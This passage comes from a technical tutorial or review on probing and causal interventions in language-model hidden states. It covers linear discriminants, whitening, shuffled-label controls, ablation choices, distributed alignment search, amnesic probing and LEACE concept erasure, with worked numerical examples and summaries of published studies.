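The discriminant has the smallest gap between the class means but separates the classes best, because the spread within each class shrinks even more. It gives the first coordinate a negative weight, although translation states have higher values on that coordinate. Most variation in the first coordinate is unrelated to the task and also appears in the second, so subtracting some of the first makes the second track the task more cleanly. If W were a multiple of the identity matrix, all three directions would coincide. They differ because of anisotropy within the classes, which also makes k-means cut long clusters in half.

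For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the log odds are a linear function of h with weights W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, therefore finds the discriminant given enough data and no penalty. A penalty on large weights turns the direction back towards the mean difference, so two probes trained with different penalties can point in quite different directions. Adding 1 to both diagonal entries of W has a similar effect and turns the discriminant from 101° to 82°, while adding 10 turns it to 53°.

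### Separating classes and describing them

A probe's weight vector w separates the classes, but it may not point in the direction in which they differ. To correct for this, Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 multiplying w by the covariance matrix C. The result, Cw, is called the activation pattern. In the example, C times the discriminant points exactly along (1, 1), the difference of means.

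In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) compared these directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They recorded hidden states while the models reasoned step by step through questions from 25 tasks. They then copied each state into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately, and labelled the state by whether that answer was correct. They trained linear probes to predict this label from the state.

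Across 150 probes, the median cosine similarity between a probe's weights and its activation pattern was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, or angles of about 73° and 77°. The activation pattern and the difference of means had a median cosine of 0.99, largely because the two are algebraically parallel for any discriminant. The weights were also less stable than the difference of means. When the researchers trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions, the two least similar weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the differences of means.

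The distinction matters when removing the task information. In the example, projecting out the discriminant leaves the direction (5, 1), along which the classes are still 0.56 standard deviations apart. Projecting out the mean difference makes the class means equal, and no linear predictor can then beat a constant guess, according to a theorem by Belrose and colleagues cited in *The Geometry of Truth*. The classes can still differ in spread or shape, which a nonlinear probe might detect.

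*The Geometry of Truth* also compares the two directions by steering. With directions from statements about cities, adding the mean difference in the 13-billion-parameter model moved its true-or-false output for false translations 77% of the way to its output for true ones. Adding the logistic-regression direction moved it only 13%, although both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the mean difference moved the output 58% of the way and the regression direction 55%. Part of the gap in the smaller model may be due to the regression vector being shorter, because the researchers scaled each vector to raise its own probe's score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. In the example, the same rule would give the discriminant a length of 0.78 and the mean difference a length of 1.41.

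### Whitening and the choice of inner product

Whitening with W instead of C, using the map h → W^(−1/2)h, evens out the spread within each class. The top principal component, the discriminant and the mean difference then all lie along the same line. In the original coordinates, this is equivalent to replacing the ordinary inner product xᵀy with xᵀW⁻¹y, as Mahalanobis distance does. An inner product defines lengths and right angles, so the methods give different directions because they measure these differently.

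In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) asked which inner product suits a language model. The model's predictions depend only on the scores λ·γ, where λ is the final hidden state and γ is a token's row of the unembedding matrix. If we multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of Aᵀ, the scores stay the same, but the angles between the vectors can change greatly. For example, stretching the first axis tenfold turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. The training loss depends only on the scores, so it cannot determine which angles are right.

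Park and colleagues therefore add a requirement. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of all such pairs perpendicular. They estimate it as

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding rows, with every token in the vocabulary counting equally. Whitening these rows turns this into the ordinary inner product.

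The formula relies on the strong assumptions that there are enough mutually separable concepts to span the whole space and that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Even then, one scale factor per dimension remains undetermined. Park and colleagues set all of these factors to 1 without a principle for choosing them, which amounts to measuring each concept in units of its spread over the vocabulary.

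The formula applies to token vectors rather than hidden states. For final hidden states, the matching squared length is λᵀCov(γ)λ, the variance of the scores that λ gives to the vocabulary. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses this length as an alternative to ordinary length when estimating concept directions from activations. The argument does not cover middle layers, whose states reach the unembedding matrix only after further processing.

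Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, including verb forms, plurals and pairs of languages. Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, while related ones, such as the verb forms, were not. The ordinary inner product worked almost as well, although the direction for word frequency overlapped with those for many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, only the causal version gave a sensible pattern. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* suggests that ordinary angles can be meaningful because gradient descent can favour solutions that place independent concepts at nearly right angles.

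Near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats a related analysis from the same line of work with made-up categories of unrelated words, with opposite emotions, and with a random unembedding matrix. The directions were nearly perpendicular after whitening in every case. Whitening pushes token vectors apart, and random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway. This also weakens the conclusions of studies such as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which takes near-zero inner products as evidence that two languages are separable.

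The similarities between related concepts are more interesting, but some of them could also arise without training. If three token vectors a, b and c are perpendicular and equally long, b − a and c − a have a cosine of 0.5 because they share a. Park and colleagues' verb concepts share words in the same way. For example, "accept" appears in both "accept, accepts" and "accept, accepted". Running the same word pairs through an untrained matrix would show how much of the similarity the shared words account for.

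*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether whitening helps transfer concept directions between languages. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons. A control with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors beat it in 51.0%. Whitening therefore gave no clear benefit, and the model's own eigenvectors did no better than random ones.

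They also report that concept directions lie mainly in low-variance directions of the unembedding covariance, with an average score of −0.28, where 0 means that a direction is spread in proportion to the variance. But random directions also score below 0, because they are chosen without regard to the variance. The concepts' average score was only 0.08 lower than that of random directions, and four of the 17 models did not show the effect. The result suggests that the top components of the unembedding matrix can miss a concept. The principal components of the hidden states come from a different covariance matrix and would have to be tested separately.

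### Directions that arise by chance

Any of the label-based methods will return a direction even if the labels are meaningless. Suppose two tasks have identical clouds with variance 1 in each of 4,096 directions, and we record 100 hidden states for each. Each sample mean is about √(4096/100) = 6.4 from the true mean, so the two sample means are about 9 apart. Along the line between them, the 200 states form two separate groups about 9 standard deviations apart, but new states from the same tasks would show no separation.

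Probes overfit even more easily. A linear probe in n − 1 or more dimensions can fit any labelling of n points, unless the points are specially arranged, for example with three on a line.

Testing on new hidden states removes this problem only if they are independent of the training states. Consecutive states from one text are strongly correlated, so Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all states from the same question on the same side of the train-test split.

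To check the whole procedure, the researcher shuffles the labels at random, repeats every step, including any choice of layer or rank, and compares the real score with the scores from many shuffles. If the real score is higher than all the scores from 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports ten shuffles for small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. The shuffles moved each sequence's labels as a block to another sequence, which preserved any link between label and position. On the odd-or-even task, probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the real labels scored at least 99.97%.

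Sometimes shuffled labels have to preserve a shortcut that the probe could use. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's data, states early in the reasoning were more likely to produce the right answer, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. Probes trained on the real labels averaged 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. When they shuffled labels only among states at the same position, control probes averaged 0.55 and 0.53, so position explains little of the result.

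The control tasks from the first section test for a different shortcut, memorising individual words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same in every sentence. A probe that has memorised the words can therefore predict these labels in new sentences, which it could not do with fully shuffled labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

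| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe's tiny advantage in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the hidden states. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4.

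Selectivity is also an imperfect measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task always gives "love" the same label, while the real task can label it a noun or a verb, so the two tasks differ in more than the randomness of their labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially on a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily a probe can read word identity from the hidden states, as well as on the probe's capacity.

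New tasks are a harder test than new examples because the wording and answer format often change too. Mehrafarin and Konstas applied each probe to the 24 tasks it was not trained on. In both models, 587 of the 600 combinations scored above chance, but the average AUROC was only 0.66 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen. The probes' directions are therefore partly shared between tasks, but much of what each probe detects is specific to its own task.

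### How many directions to keep

The means of K tasks span at most K − 1 directions around their centre, which limits the dimension of the subspace. Some of these directions may reflect only sampling error. Even if ten tasks had the same distribution of representations, their sample means would normally produce nine nonzero singular values. A good test is to recompute the singular values many times with shuffled task labels and keep only the directions whose real values exceed nearly all the shuffled ones.

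Another option is to increase the rank until accuracy on held-out data stops improving. Hewitt and Liang limited their linear probe to rank 10, although it had to distinguish 45 parts of speech. Its accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 97.0%, and its selectivity rose from 26 to 33.

A probe can succeed at a rank lower than the number of directions in which the classes differ. For example, a linear probe can identify 45 classes arranged around a circle using only two directions. A low rank shows how few directions are enough to decode the label, but the model might use others. The rank should be chosen without the final test data, because trying many ranks makes it more likely that one will score well by chance.

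### Comparing subspaces

Researchers often want to know whether two methods, or two tasks, give the same subspace. They can compare the subspaces using principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen in their own subspace. If the columns of U and V form orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles.

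A common overlap score for two k-dimensional subspaces is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between them, which is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the score averages k/d, because each squared coordinate of a random unit vector averages 1/d and projecting onto the second subspace keeps k coordinates.

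In three dimensions, the plane of the first two axes and the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) have principal angles of 0° and 53°. Their overlap, the mean squared cosine of these angles, is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68, just above the 2/3 expected for two random planes. For two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the expected overlap is only 0.0024.

The average squared cosine between random directions in 4096 dimensions is 1/4096, but this baseline is too low for an anisotropic cloud, because sampling errors are largest in the directions with the most variance. With a participation ratio of 25, two mean differences computed from random labels have an average squared cosine of about 1/25, or 0.04. Subspaces computed from shuffled labels give a fairer baseline. Principal angles also depend on the inner product, so whitening the states can change the overlap.

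### Splitting the space without labels

Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, split the entire space into perpendicular subspaces without using labels. Their method, neighbour-distance minimisation, trains a rotation matrix R, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does, but without a causal model to match. It divides the coordinates of Rh into blocks and minimises

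(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾‖

Here ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is block s of the rotated hidden state n, and n* is that state's nearest neighbour within the block.

Many variables take only one value at a time. The previous token, for instance, cannot be both "the" and "under". Suppose a hidden state contains two independent variables with ten possible values each. If each variable has its own block, each block contains only ten distinct points, so most states have a neighbour at distance 0. A block that mixes parts of both variables can contain 100 distinct points, which are further apart. Minimising the distances between neighbours therefore favours blocks that are as independent of one another as possible.

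The method starts with small blocks of equal size. During training, it estimates the mutual information between blocks, a measure of how much information one block gives about another, and merges pairs when it exceeds a threshold. The final block sizes therefore depend on both the data and the threshold. In a toy model with two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, the method recovered two six-dimensional blocks that matched the groups.

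Huang and Hahn then tested it on GPT-2 Small with five pieces of information whose role earlier studies had traced, such as the position of a sentence's subject. They replaced one block at a time with its value from an input where that information was different. If a single block holds the information, only replacing that block should have a large effect. They measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all blocks have equal effects and close to 1 if one block accounts for nearly all of the total effect.

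| Method | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neighbour-distance minimisation | 0.71 |
| Clustered sparse-autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Principal components, two orderings | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

The 0.71 is probably somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the best training settings and the other methods had to use the block sizes found by neighbour-distance minimisation. The results also varied, and one test gave only 0.50 before any adjustment for block size or variance.

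Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts containing a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and asked which prize the person won. The model repeated the false answer about 60% of the time. Replacing one 256-dimensional block of the representation with its value for an invented person raised this to 100%, which suggests that the block carries the model's stored knowledge. A different 64-dimensional block affected only the model's use of the false statement.

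The initial blocks had at least 32 dimensions, so the method could not isolate a variable that occupies only one or two. It also assumes that different variables occupy perpendicular subspaces. Because it splits up the whole hidden state, a researcher still has to work out which block, if any, tracks a given task.

### Subspaces from attention weights

We can also look for a subspace using the model's weights, which determine the directions each component can read. An attention head reads a hidden state through a value matrix V and writes the result through an output matrix O. Their product OV maps the hidden state to what the head would add to the residual stream, and its rank is at most the head's dimension, which is far below d.

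Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, applied this to two kinds of heads in Llama-2-7b that earlier work had identified. Concept heads copy the meaning of an earlier word, and token heads copy its exact form. For each kind, they added up the matrices of the top 80 heads:

L = Σ OV

They tested L on analogies. For "Athens is to Greece as Beijing is to China", they computed L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China) and checked whether L(Beijing) was the nearest of the task's words. Accuracy was 47% with the raw hidden states and 80% with the concept version of L. On capital cities, the concept version did as well as the model itself did after five worked examples. The token version worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Summing all the model's heads worked less well on most tasks, so the choice of heads matters.

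Each head's matrix has low rank, but the sum of 80 of them has the full rank of 4,096, so neither version of L selects a subspace. To get one, Feucht and colleagues kept only the largest singular values of L and set the rest to zero. Accuracy held up with as few as 256, so a 256-dimensional subspace is enough for these analogies.

L also changes distances within that subspace. The squared distance between L(x) and L(y) is (x − y)ᵀLᵀL(x − y), so applying L is equivalent to choosing an inner product, as whitening is, but the choice is based on what certain heads read instead of the variance of the data. Projecting the hidden states onto the same 256 directions with equal weight and repeating the test would show how much of the improvement comes from the subspace and how much from the rescaling.

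## Testing whether the model uses a subspace

Researchers use four interventions to test whether a model uses a subspace that tracks the task. Each one changes the hidden state at one layer and lets the remaining layers compute the output.

### Four interventions

Let the columns of P be an orthonormal basis of the subspace, so that PPᵀh is the projection of h onto it, and let μ be the mean hidden state. In an interchange, the model processes the base input b, and the replacement comes from the source input s.

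| Intervention | New hidden state | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − PPᵀ(h − μ) | Necessity: does the model need the contents of the subspace? |
| Retention | μ + PPᵀ(h − μ) | Sufficiency: are those contents enough? |
| Interchange | h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b) | Necessity or sufficiency, depending on the two inputs |
| Steering | h + αv | Controllability: can a push along v change the output? |

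The eight-point cloud from the section on anisotropy has mean (10, 0, 0), and its second coordinate is +1 for translation and −1 for summarising. If the subspace is the second axis, ablation turns the hidden state (13, 1, −1) into (13, 0, −1), and retention turns it into (10, 1, 0). Interchange with the summarising state (7, −1, 1) and steering with αv = (0, −2, 0) both turn it into (13, −1, −1). But steering adds the same vector to every state, so a second coordinate that is already −1 becomes −3, which no real input produces.

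If ablating the subspace lowers accuracy more than ablating random subspaces of the same dimension, the model needed something in the subspace. If accuracy stays the same, the rest of the state was enough for the task, but the model may still have been using the subspace.

Retention needs similar controls. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) compares keeping only a candidate subspace with keeping only a random subspace of the same dimension, and with keeping only what lies outside the candidate. In a language model, retention at a single token leaves the other tokens' hidden states intact, so attention in later layers can restore some of the lost information.

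*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that the direction of an interchange determines what it tests. Suppose a model answers one prompt correctly and fails on a corrupted version. Copying the subspace's contents from the correct run into the corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary for the correct answer. If the subspace is the whole space, the interchange is the same as whole-state patching.

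Steering is the weakest evidence that a model uses a subspace. If the output is the sign of h₁ + h₃ and h₃ is 0 on every real input, adding a large number to h₃ makes every output positive, even though h₃ never contributes to a normal answer. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) nevertheless uses the word "sufficiency" for a steering test. In that test, the researchers add a multiple of a unit vector to a model without fine-tuning it. To test necessity, they subtract a subspace of at most four dimensions, out of 5,120, at three layers during fine-tuning.

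### What replaces the removed part

The ablation formula above replaces the removed contents with their mean. Researchers also use zero or the value from a randomly chosen input (resampling), and the measured damage can differ greatly depending on the choice.

Suppose a coordinate c is 11 when the correct answer is "yes" and 9 when it is "no", and the two answers are equally common. Later layers turn c into a logit of 4(c − 10) for "yes". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

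| Replacement for c | New value | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 or 11 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 10 | 0.69 |
| Resampled | 9 or 11, at random | 2.02 |
| Value from an input with the other answer | 11 or 9 | 4.02 |
| Zero | 0 | 20.0 |

Replacing the value with the mean, a resampled value or zero removes all its information about the answer, because none of these replacements depends on the input. With the mean, the model gives each answer a probability of 50%. With a resampled value, it gives one answer a high probability, but that answer is wrong half the time. Zero is far outside the normal range, so the model gives "no" a probability near 100% on every input.

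In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish deletion, which removes the original information, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's value with the constant a* that gives the lowest average loss, which they find by gradient descent starting from the mean. No other replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower average loss. The average loss for a random replacement is an average of the losses for the constants it can take, and this cannot be lower than the loss for a*.

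"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compares ablation methods on the attention heads and feedforward layers of GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by the other three methods therefore came from spoofing. Optimal ablation also ranked the components most similarly to the ranking obtained by swapping in their outputs from prompts with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

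*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. Using the mean removes the variation between inputs without shifting all the states relative to whatever reads them, as *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) explains for an image model. But the mean can also be unrealistic, as in the example, where c is never 10 on a real input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports Chan and colleagues' objection that zeros and means both take a model too far from the activations it can actually have.

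Interchanges use values from real states but can combine them into states that no real input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with states that fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can make the test misleading if it triggers processing that no real input triggers.

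### A bit stored twice

An ablation test can miss a subspace that the model uses if another subspace carries the same information. Suppose a hidden state stores a bit s = ±1 twice, as (s, s), with both values equally common, and the model outputs the sign of the sum of the two coordinates. Replacing either coordinate with its mean, 0, leaves the output unchanged, even though the model uses both.

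| Intervention | New state | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | (s, s) | 2s |
| Ablate the first coordinate | (0, s) | s |
| Ablate the second coordinate | (s, 0) | s |
| Ablate both | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Interchange the first coordinate with an input of opposite s | (−s, s) | 0 |

Ablating either coordinate alone changes no output, even though the model gives both the same weight, because the other coordinate is sufficient. The interchange shows that the model reads the first coordinate, because it produces a tie. Ablating that coordinate also shows this if we measure the size of the sum, which halves, and not just accuracy.

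Directions between the two axes are also misleading. Ablating a unit vector at an angle θ from the first axis leaves a sum of s(1 − sin 2θ), which is 0 only at 45°, the direction (1, 1). At 40° the sum is just 0.015s, but its sign is still right, so accuracy stays at 100%. A researcher whose estimate of (1, 1) is off by five degrees could wrongly conclude that the model does not use that direction.

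*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes a similar point with logic gates. In an OR gate with both inputs on, corrupting one input has no effect, but restoring one after corrupting both brings back the output. An AND gate behaves the opposite way. Running interchanges in both directions reveals the inputs of both kinds of gate.

Real subspaces can also score high on sufficiency and low on necessity. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies three kinds of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Its necessity score compares how much three interventions change the next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence:

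necessity = (KL(subspace) − KL(random)) / (KL(whole state) − KL(random))

The first term comes from ablating the subspace, the second from ablating random directions, and the third from zeroing the entire state at that layer. Eight-dimensional subspaces scored 0.86, 0.98 and 0.40 on sufficiency, but all necessity scores were below 0.07. Redundancy could explain the low necessity scores. The denominator could also explain them, because zeroing an entire state causes a lot of spoofing, which makes every subspace look unimportant by comparison.

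### Distributed alignment search

An interchange can also serve as a training signal for finding the subspace. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose. One of their tasks gives a network four objects, w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The method works as follows:

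1. State a causal model. Here it computes a left variable, whether w = x, and a right variable, whether y = z. It outputs "true" if the two variables are equal.
2. Build pairs of inputs. The base (A, A, B, C) has left = true and right = false, so its answer is "false". The source (D, E, F, F) has left = false and right = true, so its answer is also "false". If the base takes the source's left value, both variables are false and the causal model outputs "true". This output is the pair's counterfactual label c.
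3. Choose a layer and a dimension k. A rotation matrix R turns both hidden states, the first k coordinates of the source replace those of the base, and the inverse rotation turns the result back. If the first k rows of R are the columns of P, this is the interchange h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b).
4. Train R by gradient descent, with the network's own weights frozen, to minimise the average of −log p(c) over the pairs. Here p(c) is the probability the network gives to the counterfactual label after the interchange.
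5. Measure interchange accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the counterfactual label. New pairs give the fairest result.

In step 2, neither input has the answer "true" on its own, so a subspace that carries only the source's answer would fail on this pair.

A small network by Geiger and colleagues shows why the rotation matters. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20°, and it outputs "true" if the sum of the units exceeds 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). If we change the hidden state for (0, 1) so that it encodes a first input of 1, the network should output "true". Replacing only the first hidden unit with its value for (1, 1) gives (0.60, 0.94), whose sum of 1.54 is too small. Replacing the component along the direction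 (0.94, 0.34), which encodes the first input, gives (0.60, 1.28) and the expected output.

On the matching task, DAS reached an interchange accuracy of 1.00 for both variables in the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer. The best result from a search over groups of individual neurons was 0.60. A rival causal model, in which the layer stores the identity of the first object, stayed close to 0.50, which is chance level.

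The second experiment supported the original causal model less well. Geiger and colleagues used a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word. At layer 9, they found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies the other, with perfect interchange accuracy. But it split into two smaller subspaces, one for the identity of each word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The subspace therefore stored the identities of the words, and later layers could compute the relation from them.

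These accuracies are the best of three runs on the training pairs, so they are probably optimistic. Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to untrained networks and found that interchange accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layers were far wider than the input. The search can therefore produce effects that the network never learned. The original method requires a manual search for k, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that search with a learned mask over the rotated coordinates.

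### Amnesic probing

Other researchers try to erase a property completely and then measure what the model can no longer do. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) does this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the property, projects its weight directions out of the hidden states, trains a new classifier on the result, and repeats until no classifier does clearly better than always guessing the most common label.

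"Amnesic Probing" erased six grammatical and related properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before the erasure, accuracy was 94%, because the model could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, out of 768 | Word accuracy after INLP | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
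| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the effect of erasing it. Six properties are too few to establish this in general, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that a model doesn't always use information a probe can detect. A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet erasing this information did not reduce word accuracy.

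The large effects are harder to interpret because removing 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly everything in the hidden state. Even removing that many random directions left an accuracy of only 12%. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, INLP made 820 projections for grammatical relations, more than the 768 dimensions of the space. INLP and random removal both left an accuracy of 4.67%.

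INLP needs so many steps because it removes the directions that classifiers use to separate the classes. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, projecting out the discriminant left the classes 0.56 standard deviations apart. The next classifier can use this remaining difference, so INLP must project again, and each further projection can also remove unrelated information.

### Erasing a property in one step

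*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that if every class has the same mean representation, no linear predictor can predict the class better than a constant output does. It also proves the converse. When the means are equal, a linear predictor's average output is the same for every class. Under any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, always giving that average output is at least as good as letting the output vary.

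LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the class means equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible on average. With C as the total covariance and y as the label in numerical form, the edit is

r(h) = h − C^(1/2) Q C^(−1/2) (h − μ)

where Q projects onto the span of the columns of C^(−1/2) Cov(h, y). The formula whitens the states, finds the part that correlates with the label, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it. For two classes whose means differ by δ, it simplifies to

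r(h) = h − δ · δᵀC⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀC⁻¹δ)

LEACE therefore uses the discriminant direction to set how much to remove, and removes it along the difference of means. In the previous section's example, δ is (1, 1) and the discriminant is proportional to (−1, 5). For a centred state (x₁, x₂), LEACE subtracts (5x₂ − x₁)/4 from both coordinates. Both LEACE and orthogonally projecting out (1, 1) make the class means equal, but the average squared size of the edit is 2.25 for LEACE and 4.5 for the projection, so LEACE preserves more of the rest of the state.

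*LEACE* also repeats the amnesic probing of BERT, with 18 part-of-speech tags and one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8, and its largest effect was at layer 11, the second-to-last layer.

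The researchers conclude that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. But the erasure removes only what a linear predictor can read, so later layers can still recompute the part of speech from the word and its context. Six layers remain to do this after an erasure at layer 6, but only one remains after an erasure at layer 11. The effect may therefore peak late partly because fewer layers remain to recover the information.

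To prevent recovery, the researchers also erased part of speech from the input to every layer. In LLaMA-7B, the text-prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same rank left it at 0.69. An older eraser that does not correct for correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24, so more than half of that increase came from the choice of eraser.

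Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the 2020 experiments with INLP, LEACE and mean projection. Mean projection projects out the difference between each class's mean and the mean of all the other classes. The table shows word accuracy after each erasure and, in brackets, after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy before erasure was again 94.1%.

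| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For the first two properties, random removal did more damage than INLP. This is expected, since removing 779 random directions eliminates all 768 dimensions and removing 765 leaves only three. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions, and removing the same number of random directions did almost no damage. All three properties therefore still matter for word prediction, but the effects are much smaller than the 2020 figures. Erasing coarse part of speech now lowers accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points instead of 32.

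Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the erased label back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy for grammatical relations recovered to 97% after LEACE or mean projection but only to 87% after INLP, which suggests that INLP had removed more than the label. The 97% is higher than the original 94%, which shows that the retraining itself improves accuracy, so full recovery does not prove that an erasure removed only the label.

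### Refitting the probe

Many experiments ablate only the direction of a single probe instead of performing complete erasure. *Refit the Probe* tests whether this removes the information. The researcher trained small transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba models (a newer recurrent design) on three tasks: tracking whether a count is odd or even, following a sequence of permutations of three items, and counting open brackets. The researcher then removed the probe's direction from a hidden state and trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 trained models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

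The doubled bit explains how this can happen. If the first probe reads only the first coordinate of (s, s), ablating that coordinate leaves a perfect copy in the second. The model's accuracy then depends on which copy its later layers use, so neither a large drop nor the absence of one shows whether the model needs the information itself.

The study then used INLP to remove up to 100 of 128 directions and measured the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that was lost. On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, removing one direction had eliminated at most 4.9%. Removing the larger subspace eliminated 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated at most 3.9%. The bracket task gave less clear results at this size because removing random subspaces was also destructive. On that task, removing 32 INLP directions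 from the transformer eliminated 83%, compared with 4% for 32 random directions.

Mamba on the odd-or-even task was the exception, with an average loss of 46% and large differences between training runs. In one run, after INLP removed 23 directions, a new probe was only 51% accurate, about the same as guessing, but the model still solved the task perfectly. The model evidently did not need the information to be linearly readable at that layer.

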